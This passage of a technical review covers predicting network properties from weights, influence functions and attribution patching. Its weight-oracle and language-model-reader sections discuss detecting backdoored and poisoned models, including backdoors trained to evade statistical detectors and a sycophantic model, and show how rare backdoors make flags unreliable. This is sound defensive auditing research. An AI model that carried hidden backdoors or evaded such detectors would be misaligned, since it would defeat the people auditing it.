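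A predictor can also rank networks well while predicting the wrong values. On μP classifiers with 512 channels, one unmodified metanetwork had a Kendall's τ of 0.76, so it ordered about 88% of pairs correctly. Its R² was −1.45, so its typical error was about 1.6 times the spread of the true accuracies. The changes for equal copies left τ at 0.76 but raised R² to 0.71. Shifting and rescaling the original predictions would have raised R² to 0.68, but finding the right correction requires exact accuracies from the wide networks. For the ranking, Ma and colleagues included a null comparison that uses no wide networks and instead ranks the wide classifiers by the accuracy that the same training settings produced at 16 channels.

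These experiments varied only the width. Ma and colleagues left depth to future work and did not test transformers or language models. Their widest image-storing networks have about a million weights. People also usually train larger models for longer, which the proof does not account for.

The company with the password monitor would have another problem, because the number of heads it needs to watch depends on more than the function the model computes. If someone replaces one head with two copies and halves the output of each, the model behaves exactly as before, but the monitor has to read two heads instead of one. A metanetwork designed to ignore such copies would return the same number for both models, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

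### Weight Oracles

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers also use large models with planted answers to test predictors that read activations. These predictors have to run the model on some input, so they can miss a backdoor if they never run it on the trigger. Kabra and colleagues instead fine-tuned a language model with three billion weights, Qwen 2.5 3B, to answer questions about a network from its weights. The networks it reads are one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights that sort four-token inputs into ten classes. A learned conversion turns each row of a weight matrix into a token, and the language model receives these tokens together with a question in English.

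To find out whether the language model could use the weights at all, Kabra and colleagues first trained it to reproduce a network's calculations. When it had to reproduce a whole MLP layer in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45%. A transformer adds an MLP layer's output to the layer's input, and a classifier that saw only this input scored 45.1%. The language model was also using only the input and ignoring the MLP weights. Guessing would give 10%, so without this comparison, 45% could have looked like partial success.

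Kabra and colleagues then split up the calculation. The language model made five passes, one for each multiplication by a weight matrix, and ordinary code did everything else. This method reached 99.0% accuracy on networks the model had not seen. The result shows that a language model can learn to extract numbers from weights, but code has to combine the steps.

The audit used a reader trained on about 4,400 small networks. None had a backdoor, but many had deliberate, harmless defects such as dead neurons or added noise. The reader was tested on 100 networks, half of them with backdoors, and its answers to 13 questions were combined into one suspicion score for each network. The AUROC, here the probability that a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one, was 0.93 for one standard kind of backdoor. It fell to 0.81 on a mixture that also included fainter backdoors, some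 that used a different path through the network, and some trained to evade statistical detectors.

A detector based on a few hand-picked weight statistics did slightly better than the reader on the standard backdoors in the mixed test (AUROC 0.93 against 0.89). It was no better than chance on the faint backdoors and on those with a different path, where the reader scored 0.77 and 0.74. The reader is therefore the safer choice when the kind of backdoor is unknown. Kabra and colleagues did not test whether a smaller predictor trained on the same defects would do as well.

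Learning to simulate networks did not help the audit overall. A reader that started from the trained simulator scored 0.73 on the mixture, compared with 0.81 for one that started without it. Kabra and colleagues also expect that passing every weight to a language model will take too much compute for networks with more than a few million weights.

### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

On the standard kind of backdoor, the reader detected 94% of affected networks and wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones. If an auditor applied it to 10,000 models, of which 1% had a backdoor, and these rates still held, it would detect about 94 of the 100 affected models and wrongly flag about 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones.

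| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,074 | 7,926 | 10,000 |

Only 94 of the 2,074 flagged models, or 4.5%, have a backdoor. In the test set, where half the networks had a backdoor, the same rates would make 82% of the flags correct. The reader could still be useful as a first screen. A flag raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 4.5%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.08%.

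For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.95%. A test with 50 clean networks is too small to establish such a low rate, because even with no false alarms, the true rate could be almost 6% (at 95% confidence). An auditor would need to test about 300 clean networks without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 1%.

### General-purpose language models as readers

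*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, can read weights without special training. The model received the weights of small game-playing networks as text and named the game each had learned.

Two critics responded the next day. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, pointed out that the model read raw weights in only some of the experiments, and in others wrote and ran Python programs. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, noted that the prompts labelled the game networks' inputs, for example as "agent" or "moving objects". A few lines of code can produce pictures of which parts of the board the first layer responds to, and he thinks a person could recognise at least three of the four games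 from them.

Replications partly support this criticism. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 identified the games almost perfectly, but mostly from the input layer. Shuffling the weights reduced their accuracy to chance, so they did use the weights.

Other answers came largely from the reading model's prior knowledge. *Same Fix, Different Weights* tested Claude Opus 5.5 on networks trained for four simple control tasks. The experimenter added unused inputs and outputs to give all the networks the same shape. That shape happened to match LunarLander, one of the four tasks, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. With a second shape, which matched an unrelated benchmark, Claude wrongly named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts. The other seven answers mentioned unused inputs, and all seven were correct.

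The same study gave Claude the middle layers of small language models trained on English, Python code or Japanese in Latin letters. Claude was much better at finding structure in the weights than at inferring the training data. It found the attention head that copies repeated text in all 15 runs, but it named English as the training language every time, even for models trained on Python or Japanese. Across the whole study, it recognised all ten untrained networks.

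*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* separates the ability to group related outputs from the ability to name them by renumbering the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but it named them in the dataset's usual order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. Its stated confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since it reported 70% confidence in its wrong answer about the satellite-image network.

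Results on safety-related tasks are mixed. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Astra identified small language models that had been poisoned during training in all 10 runs, and those poisoned by later training in 7 of 10. It never found the trigger or described the harmful behaviour. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Claude was given pairs of 270-million-weight models and chose the sycophantic one, which repeats users' mistaken suggestions, in all six attempts. However, there were only three pairs, and choosing between two models is easier than judging one alone.

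Small networks may also be readable without access to their weights. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, planted relationships in simulated medical networks and asked GPT-6 Astra to find them. Without tools, it succeeded in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights, it found one kind of relationship, an interaction between two inputs, in only one of three runs. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. It did equally well when the tool gave it only the network's predictions.

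Liu and Yang conclude that computation mattered more than access to the weights. This conclusion is convincing for their networks, where the planted relationships affect ordinary predictions, so a systematic set of queries will reveal them. It may not hold for a backdoor, which might not affect any prediction the auditor thinks to request.

### Intervals that hold only for similar networks

A predictor should also give a range for its possible error. *Split conformal prediction* provides one from held-out networks:

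1. Fit the predictor on one set of small networks.
2. Compute its absolute error on 99 other small networks.
3. Sort these errors and call the 90th smallest *q*.
4. For a new network, report the prediction plus or minus *q*.

This is a 90% interval if the new network comes from the same population as the 99. Its error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. Ignoring ties, the error is no larger than *q* exactly when it ranks among the lowest 90, which has probability 90%. For *n* held-out networks and a permitted failure rate α, *q* is the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The intervals are valid for any predictor, although a bad predictor's will be wide. The 90% is an average over the population, and coverage may be lower for some kinds of network.

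The company could apply this method to 99 of its ten-head toy models. Suppose *q* is one head and the predictor returns 4 for the frontier model. The interval then runs from 3 to 5, but the exact value is 19. The error is 15 heads, which is larger than all 99 errors on the toy models. The frontier model does not belong to the population of ten-head models, so its error is not equally likely to take each rank among the 100 errors.

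Coverage falls only slightly if errors on large networks are distributed similarly to those on small ones. If the probability of any range of errors differs by at most δ between small and large networks, coverage is at least 90% − δ. But measuring δ requires exact values from large networks. If almost all errors are below one head in one group and around 15 in the other, δ is close to 1, so the lower bound on coverage is below zero and provides no guarantee.

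Reweighting can correct the interval when the two populations overlap. For example, suppose 20% of the held-out networks have at least eight heads, compared with 80% of the networks the company wants to assess. It can give each larger held-out network a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each smaller one a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, then use the weighted errors to find *q*. In general, the weight for a network with features *x* is

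*w*(*x*) = (probability of *x* in the new population) / (probability of *x* in the held-out population).

This works if networks with the same features have the same distribution of errors in both populations.

Every frontier model has more than ten heads, and no held-out network is that large. The numerator, and therefore the weight, is zero for every held-out network. This leaves no errors from which to compute *q*, so the method can guarantee 90% coverage only with an infinitely wide interval.

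Leaving size out of the features and matching networks on something else, such as the spread of their weights, might make the populations overlap and give a finite interval. But this assumes that small and large networks with the same spread of weights have the same distribution of errors, which is what the company needs to find out.

A practical check is to calibrate the predictor's interval on the smallest networks and measure its coverage at every larger size where exact values are available. If coverage falls from 90% to 60% when the width doubles, the interval is unreliable far below the size of a frontier model. Coverage that stays near 90% across many sizes is useful evidence for the predictor, but applying the interval to a frontier model still assumes that the trend continues beyond the largest network tested.

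## Estimating the effect of training data without retraining

Influence functions use calculus to estimate the effect of leaving out one training example. They need only the trained model and its training data, whereas learned predictors need exact answers from other networks. The exact effect comes from *leave-one-out retraining*, which researchers can repeat hundreds of times for a small image classifier, but each repetition for a frontier model would take as much compute as the original training run.

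### The first-order formula

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method from statistics to machine learning. Their derivation starts from a model with *n* training examples. The loss on example *z* is *L*(*z*, θ), and training finds the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss *R*(θ). If *z* receives a little extra weight ε, the new minimum satisfies

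∇*R*(θ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ) = 0,

because the gradient is zero at a minimum. For small ε the weights move only by a small amount Δ, so ∇*R* at the new minimum is about *H*Δ. Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how *R* curves around θ̂. Solving for Δ gives

Δ ≈ −ε *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

Each example's loss is multiplied by 1/*n* in the average, so removing *z* means setting ε = −1/*n*. The predicted change in the weights is then (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂). The dot product of this change and the gradient of the loss on a test example, called the query, gives the predicted change in the query's loss.

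For example, suppose the model is a single number θ, the training data are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss is ½(θ − *z*)². The best θ is the mean, 3. The curvature *H* is 1, and the gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The formula therefore predicts that removing 6 changes θ by −1, to 2. The correct value is 1.5. The predicted change is too small because the formula uses the curvature from all three examples, although only two remain.

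| Example removed | Exact new mean | Exact change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +1 | +0.67 |
| 2 | 3.5 | +0.5 | +0.33 |
| 6 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

Every estimate is two-thirds of the exact change, so the estimates give the correct ranking. With *n* examples the factor is (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the error would be 0.1% with 1,000 examples.

### Approximations added for large networks

Neural networks break most of the assumptions in the derivation. Their loss has many minima, and training usually stops before it reaches one. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights also has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. Practical methods therefore add several approximations:

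| The formula requires | Large-scale methods use |
|---|---|
| A very small change in one example's weight | The same formula for complete removal, often of many examples |
| Weights at a unique minimum | The weights at which training happened to stop |
| Positive curvature in every direction | The Gauss–Newton Hessian, which is never negative, plus a *damping* term λ |
| The exact inverse of the Hessian | An iterative solver, a factorised version for each layer (EK-FAC), compressed gradients (TrackStar), or no curvature at all |
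| A smooth measure of the behaviour | The loss on one chosen answer |

Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights, much like the localizing term in the sampler for the learning coefficient.

### Early agreement and later failures

Koh and Liang first tested the formula on logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum, using a model trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, removed each one separately and retrained the model. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. For a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, the correlation between predicted and actual changes over 100 training images was still 0.86, even though the network's training had not converged.

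Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison on larger networks. They began with a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation with retraining was 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but 0.51 without it, so an exact Hessian did not guarantee accurate estimates. On MNIST, they used the test image with the highest loss and its 40 most influential training images. The correlation was 0.87 for a small convolutional network but 0.22 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. The decline was less regular on CIFAR-10, where the correlation for some deep networks was higher without weight decay.

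For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, the correlations between the estimates and the retraining values were below 0.15 for both test images. This is weak evidence about the estimator's accuracy, because the retraining values were unreliable. Training for two more passes with all the photographs changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports a similar problem for a related method. That method's correlation with leave-one-out retraining was close to zero with few random seeds, but approached 0.9 when the experimenters averaged over hundreds.

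### What the estimator tracks instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

1. *Warm-start gap:* retraining from the original random weights can reach a different minimum from retraining that starts at the finished weights.
2. *Proximity gap:* damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
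3. *Non-convergence gap:* retraining also completes any unfinished training, which changes the model even if no example is removed.
4. *Linearization error:* the formula follows a straight line instead of the true response.
5. *Solver error:* the software inverts the Hessian only approximately.

On tasks that ranged from regression to a two-layer transformer language model, the first three parts were the largest. Bae and colleagues call these "gaps" because they come from asking a different question, and would remain even if the calculation were perfect. They define the corresponding target quantity as the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. If θₛ are the weights at which training stopped, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

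average *D*(θ, θₛ) − (1/*n*) *L*(*z*, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²,

where *D* measures how far the predictions on the training data have moved. In words, the PBRF makes the model worse at *z* while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they were.

The changes in θ under the two targets can even have opposite signs. In the example with data 1, 2 and 6, suppose training stops when θ is 1.5 and the example 2 is then removed. Full retraining raises θ to 3.5, the mean of 1 and 6. But at 1.5 the example 2 was pulling θ upward, so removing this pull lowers θ. Without damping, the PBRF is 1.25 and the influence estimate is 1.33, so the estimate is close to the PBRF but gets the direction of the retraining effect wrong.

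Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on MNIST. The table gives the rank correlation between influence estimates and three exact answers for the change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
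| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 examples removed per network, a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 is compatible with no relationship. The contrast with the last column is still clear. However, the PBRF was constructed to include the estimator's own departures from retraining, so high agreement is partly built in. The agreement shows that the calculation is accurate, but not that anyone needs this quantity. For anyone who wants to know about retraining, the difference between the PBRF and retraining counts as mismatch in the first section's split of the error.

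Later research has largely accepted the PBRF as the target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it for large language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it instead of retraining as the reference for groups of examples.

Other methods have other targets. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used logistic regression on images of clothing, where each target could be computed accurately. Ranking the training images by the effect of one extra training step gave almost no correlation with ranking them by the response of the fully re-optimised model. Comparing two estimators is therefore informative only if they have the same target, because estimators with different targets can disagree even when both are accurate.

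### Retraining on random subsets

The effect of a single example is often too small to measure, so researchers now usually remove many at once. The standard test is the *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, for example by leaving out 1% or half of it.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record its loss on a query.
3. Predict each loss by adding up the influence scores of the examples left out.
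4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.
5. Repeat for other queries and average the correlations.

Even a perfect estimator can score below 1, because two training runs on the same subset give different models. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for this effect. If ρ is the correlation without noise, *v* is the variance from random seeds divided by the variance from the choice of subset, and each subset is retrained *R* times, the expected correlation is

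ρ / √(1 + *v*/*R*).

For ResNet-9, an image classifier, the estimated *v* was 3.43. A perfect estimator would have an LDS of about 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, *v* was 0.39, and a perfect estimator would score 0.85 and 0.96. The same LDS can therefore be poor for one model and nearly perfect for another. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two retrainings per subset and correct for it. They reproduced the usual score, which uses five retrainings per subset, with two to five times fewer retrainings overall.

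The LDS is also limited because it tests only sums of individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that such sums can lose the joint effects of examples. Suppose two documents state the same fact and either is enough to teach it. The model then loses the fact only if both are removed. No pair of fixed scores can describe this correctly, just as testing components separately fails on an OR gate.

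### Tests on language models

The most accurate predictions so far come from differentiating through the whole training process. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the random seed and the order of the data, so that the same data always produce the same model. It then works backward through every training step to compute the exact derivative of a query's loss with respect to each training example's weight. The only remaining approximation is treating the loss as a linear function of those weights.

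MAGIC was tested on Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion weights, by fine-tuning a small set of added weights on instruction data. With a random 1% of the data removed, its LDS was 0.97, while two older methods did no better than chance. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods because they predict the average over many seeds, not the result of one particular run. MAGIC's accuracy also fell as more data was removed. It takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and the computation has to be repeated for each query.

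Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tried the same method on models with 86 and 152 million weights, trained from scratch to learn arithmetic from a mixture of web text and synthetic problems. Over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. At that rate it ends up at least 10⁵² times as large, which is beyond the range of 32-bit floating-point numbers, and 45% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the growth made all the scores finite but not accurate, with an LDS of 0.22 and 0.17 on two seeds.

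The method worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of the larger model, trained for 100 steps on new data, and calculated the influence of only those data. The LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 in four of these windows. In the smaller model, the score fell to −0.08 when a window was extended to 400 steps, although the batch size also differed. Short windows suit larger models because each retraining takes only 100 steps, but they measure only what the model learned in those steps.

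Even an accurate score for one run may not apply to another. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the rankings of the same pieces of text had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns across types of data did recur. For instance, worked examples were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful pieces. When the experimenters deleted all worked examples over a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletions of the same size. The test problems used the same format as the worked examples, so the model may have lost the format as well as some of the arithmetic.

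The largest model that researchers have retrained to test influence scores appears to be OLMo2-7B, which has seven billion weights. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied it and three smaller models in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They repeated only the fine-tuning, starting each time from the same pretrained model. They used EK-FAC to predict which 2.5% of examples would most encourage a model to decline questions that have no known answer, and which 2.5% would most discourage this. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and was no more reliable than doing the same to random examples.

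Influence scores have passed some retraining tests on smaller models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites a concurrent study by Dai and colleagues of 15 grammatical patterns, in which removing the most influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number of random ones. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain a given pattern or fact, and confirmed which data the models had learned it from. The examples with high influence scores were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact itself.

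Researchers have calculated influence scores on much larger models than they have retrained. Sindlinger and colleagues mention a study by Ruis and colleagues that used models with up to 35 billion weights. In that study, documents that support a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. Without retraining, nobody knows whether the scores missed important documents or the models relied on other documents.

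### When the sources are known

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty by fine-tuning the four-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. The model could have learned these facts only from the documents they wrote. With one document per fact, the method TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them, and the success rate of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, a keyword search, did well throughout, though the invented names made its task easy.

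One cause is the loss, whose gradient usually contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives a token. At *p* = 0.99 the factor is 0.01, so the words that state a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

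The experiment also separates the effect of removing a document from whether that document teaches a given fact, which are easy to confuse. When 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one probably has little effect, so a low leave-one-out score for each would be correct, but someone looking for the sources of the fact would still want all 50.

### Uses that do not depend on retraining

An estimator that predicts the effect of retraining poorly can still be useful for choosing which examples to examine. Koh and Liang changed the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset and found that checking emails in order of influence score uncovered the wrong labels faster than checking them at random or in order of loss. A person reads each email before correcting its label, so a bad score wastes time but does not damage the data. The PBRF is a reasonable target for this use, and Bae and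 colleagues report that it also identifies mislabelled examples.

Luo and colleagues also used the influence scores to choose which training examples to rewrite. When they kept the questions in the selected examples but rewrote the answers to decline, the models declined more often. When they rewrote the responses to give an answer, the models declined less often. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than when they rewrote random examples. These results show that the scores can be used to find good places to intervene, but they are not evidence that the scores are accurate, because the influence formula does not predict the effect of rewriting.

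Evaluations for these uses should compare the scores with simpler ways of choosing examples that take less computation. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of practical tasks such as filtering toxic data and tracing facts, found that no method was best on every task and that simple baselines were sometimes sufficient.

Testing a claim about what a model would have learned from different data requires retraining. Suppose the company with the password monitor wants to know which training documents caused its model to repeat passwords. It could use influence scores to choose 1,000 documents to read, and compare the results with a keyword search. But to promise that removing those documents will stop the next model from repeating passwords, it would have to delete them, train again and test the new model. Influence scores are not enough for that promise because other documents may cause the same behaviour,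 and the next training run may depend on different examples.

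## Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements on the large model

Retraining a frontier model to check one influence score is infeasible, but some other exact values take little compute to measure individually. Patching one component, for example, takes a single run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers can't patch them all, but they can patch a few hundred and use the results to correct a fast estimate of the rest.

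### Attribution patching

The usual fast estimate is *attribution patching*. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaced the separate runs with one gradient calculation. Let *M* be the output of interest, such as the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. If a component has the activation *a* on the current prompt and *a*′ on the other prompt, the exact effect of patching it is *M*(*a*′) − *M*(*a*). Attribution patching estimates this effect as

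(*a*′ − *a*) · ∇*M*(*a*),

the change in the activation times the slope of *M* at the starting point. Two forward runs give the activations, and one backward run gives the slopes for all components at once. For patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda calculates a speedup of about 30,000 times.

The estimate is exact if *M* follows a straight line from *a* to *a*′, but it misses any curvature. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions and, for simplicity, *M* is the weight on the first, given by the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). On the current prompt, *a* is 4 and the weight is 0.982. Patching changes *a* to 0 and the weight to 0.5, so the exact effect is −0.482. The curve is almost flat at 4, with a slope of 0.0177, so attribution patching gives −4 × 0.0177 = −0.071, which makes a component with a large effect appear to have almost none.

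Kramár and colleagues found that this kind of saturated attention is a common reason for missed components. Their improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. It also addresses cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. For example, if a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, its total effect is 0.10. An estimate that overstates only the indirect part by 10% gives 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01.

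A more general remedy is to add the curvature term, ½*M*″(*a*)(*a*′ − *a*)². When the change is large, it helps to divide it into steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at each one. In the attention example, the estimates are:

| Method | Effect |
|---|---|
| Slope only | −0.071 |
| Slope and curvature, one step | −0.207 |
| Slope and curvature, four steps | −0.479 |
| Exact | −0.482 |

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) applied this correction to models with up to nine billion weights and found that most of the relevant curvature comes from the network after the patched component. This downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it, so corrections based on the component alone made the estimates much worse.

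The errors given here are averages over the five components with the largest exact effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of exact effects. On the two-name task, the error for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 20% to 8% with one step of the correction and to 3.5% with five. On factual completion, five steps reduced it only from 53% to 49%. In Pythia-410M, a single step raised the error on the two-name task from 22% to 47%, because the changes in activation were too large for one step. The correction can also help find a component that attribution patching misses. One head in GPT-2 small ranks 7th by its exact effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

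A large curvature term also warns that an estimate may be wrong. At the threshold Zhang and Wang recommend, it flagged 89% of the estimates in Pythia-410M that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. Finding out how large the errors are requires exact measurements.

### Correcting the unmeasured components with GUIDED-AP

An exact measurement replaces one estimate and also reveals its error. If other estimates have similar errors, the same measurement can improve them too. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use this idea in a method called GUIDED-AP. One layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 MLP neurons, and for a single prompt the method works as follows:

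1. Estimate the effect of every neuron by attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and pick eight neurons at random from each. These 64 neurons are the *pilot*.
3. Patch each pilot neuron, subtract its estimate from its exact effect, and take the median of these 64 errors.
4. Patch the 192 neurons outside the pilot that have the largest estimates.
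5. Report the exact effect for all 256 patched neurons. For the other 14,080, report the estimate plus the median error.

The method uses the median because a few errors are very large. Suppose five estimates are too low by 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.50. These errors total 0.56. Adding the median error, 0.02, to every estimate reduces the total to 0.50, but adding the mean, 0.112, raises it to 0.78 because it improves one estimate and makes the other four worse.

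The natural baseline uses the same computing time to check the largest estimates exactly and leaves the rest uncorrected. Compared with this baseline, GUIDED-AP reduced the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% on the two-name task, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual completion. The reductions were 11 to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% on Qwen3-32B, where the method patched only 1% of the 25,600 neurons in a layer. The 32B result for the two-name task comes from only ten prompts. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the same estimates against more precisely calculated effects, the reductions were smaller, at 10 to 23% on Gemma and 8 to 14% on the 32B model.

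The errors were already small before these improvements. The table gives the total error as a percentage of the total exact effect, for 30 prompts per task on Gemma.

| Method | Two names | Factual completion | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% |
| Exact checks of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 1.73% | 0.91% |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% |

Both GUIDED-AP and the baseline found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction adds little for someone who only wants to find those. Patching every neuron in a layer took 53 to 125 seconds per prompt, while GUIDED-AP took 1.3 to 2.7 seconds, so the time saved matters mainly for analyses that cover many layers or prompts.

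The random pilot is essential. Zhang and colleagues tried a version without it, in which they patched the 256 neurons with the largest estimates and applied those neurons' median error to all the others. This nearly doubled the error on two of the three Gemma tasks, because neurons with large estimates have different errors from typical neurons.

### Reusing errors across prompts

A component's error may also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts for each task and calculated the mean error of each measured head. They then added this mean error to the head's average estimate over 100 new prompts, without patching anything on those prompts.

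On factual completion, the correction reduced the error in the average effects by 75% for Qwen3-8B and 79% for Qwen2.5-7B, although the measurements covered only 13 to 18% of the heads. Using the 1,600 exact effects directly as averages gave 6 to 15 times as much error as the correction, depending on the model and task. One likely reason is that a head's effect varies more between prompts than the error of its estimate does.

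On the two-name task, the same correction raised the error for Qwen2.5-7B by 52%, probably because the exact measurements were not random. They covered the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt, so a head was measured mainly on prompts where its estimate was unusually large, and its errors there may not be typical. A correction reduces the error only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true average error. If a head's average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 leaves 0.15. For agreement, the correction had no reliable effect.

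Zhang and colleagues also used past errors to choose which heads to patch on new prompts. With 16 exact checks per prompt, this reduced the error on the two-name task by 12% for Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures assume an analysis of 10,000 prompts. For 100 prompts, the initial measurements were never worthwhile, and checking the largest estimates worked better.

### The prediction-powered estimate of a mean

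Exact measurements are most useful when they are a random sample and the goal is an average. Suppose researchers want the average exact value *T* over a large population of cases, such as all combinations of a head and a prompt. They have estimates *g* for *N* random cases, and both *g* and *T* for another *n* random cases. The *prediction-powered* estimate of the average is

(mean of *g* over the *N* cases) + (mean of *T* − *g* over the *n* cases).

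The first mean is precise because *N* is large, but it includes any consistent error of the estimator. The second mean measures that error and removes it. If every estimate is 3 too high, for instance, the second mean is −3. The variance of the result is

Var(*g*)/*N* + Var(*T* − *g*)/*n*,

compared with Var(*T*)/*n* for the average of the *n* exact values alone.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 estimates and 200 exact values, and the variance is 1 for the exact values, 0.75 for the estimates and 0.25 for the errors. The standard error of the mean is then about half as large with the estimates as without them. Reaching the same precision without estimates would take about 755 exact values.

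| Data used | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 exact values only | 1/200 | 0.071 |
| With these estimates | 0.75/10,000 + 0.25/200 | 0.036 |
| With estimates unrelated to the truth | 0.75/10,000 + 1.75/200 | 0.094 |

The last row shows that bad estimates can make the result less precise than one based on the exact values alone. To prevent this, researchers can multiply every *g* by a factor chosen from the sample, where a factor of zero means the estimates are not used.

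The standard error can be misleading if a few cases have very large errors. In a GPT-2 example from Zhang and colleagues, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. If four components out of 10,000 accounted for that much, a random sample of 200 would miss all four about 92% of the time, and the calculated standard error would then be far too small. A partial solution is to measure exactly the cases with the largest estimates and sample only from the rest. This works if large errors tend to come with large estimates, but they don't always, as the saturated attention head shows.

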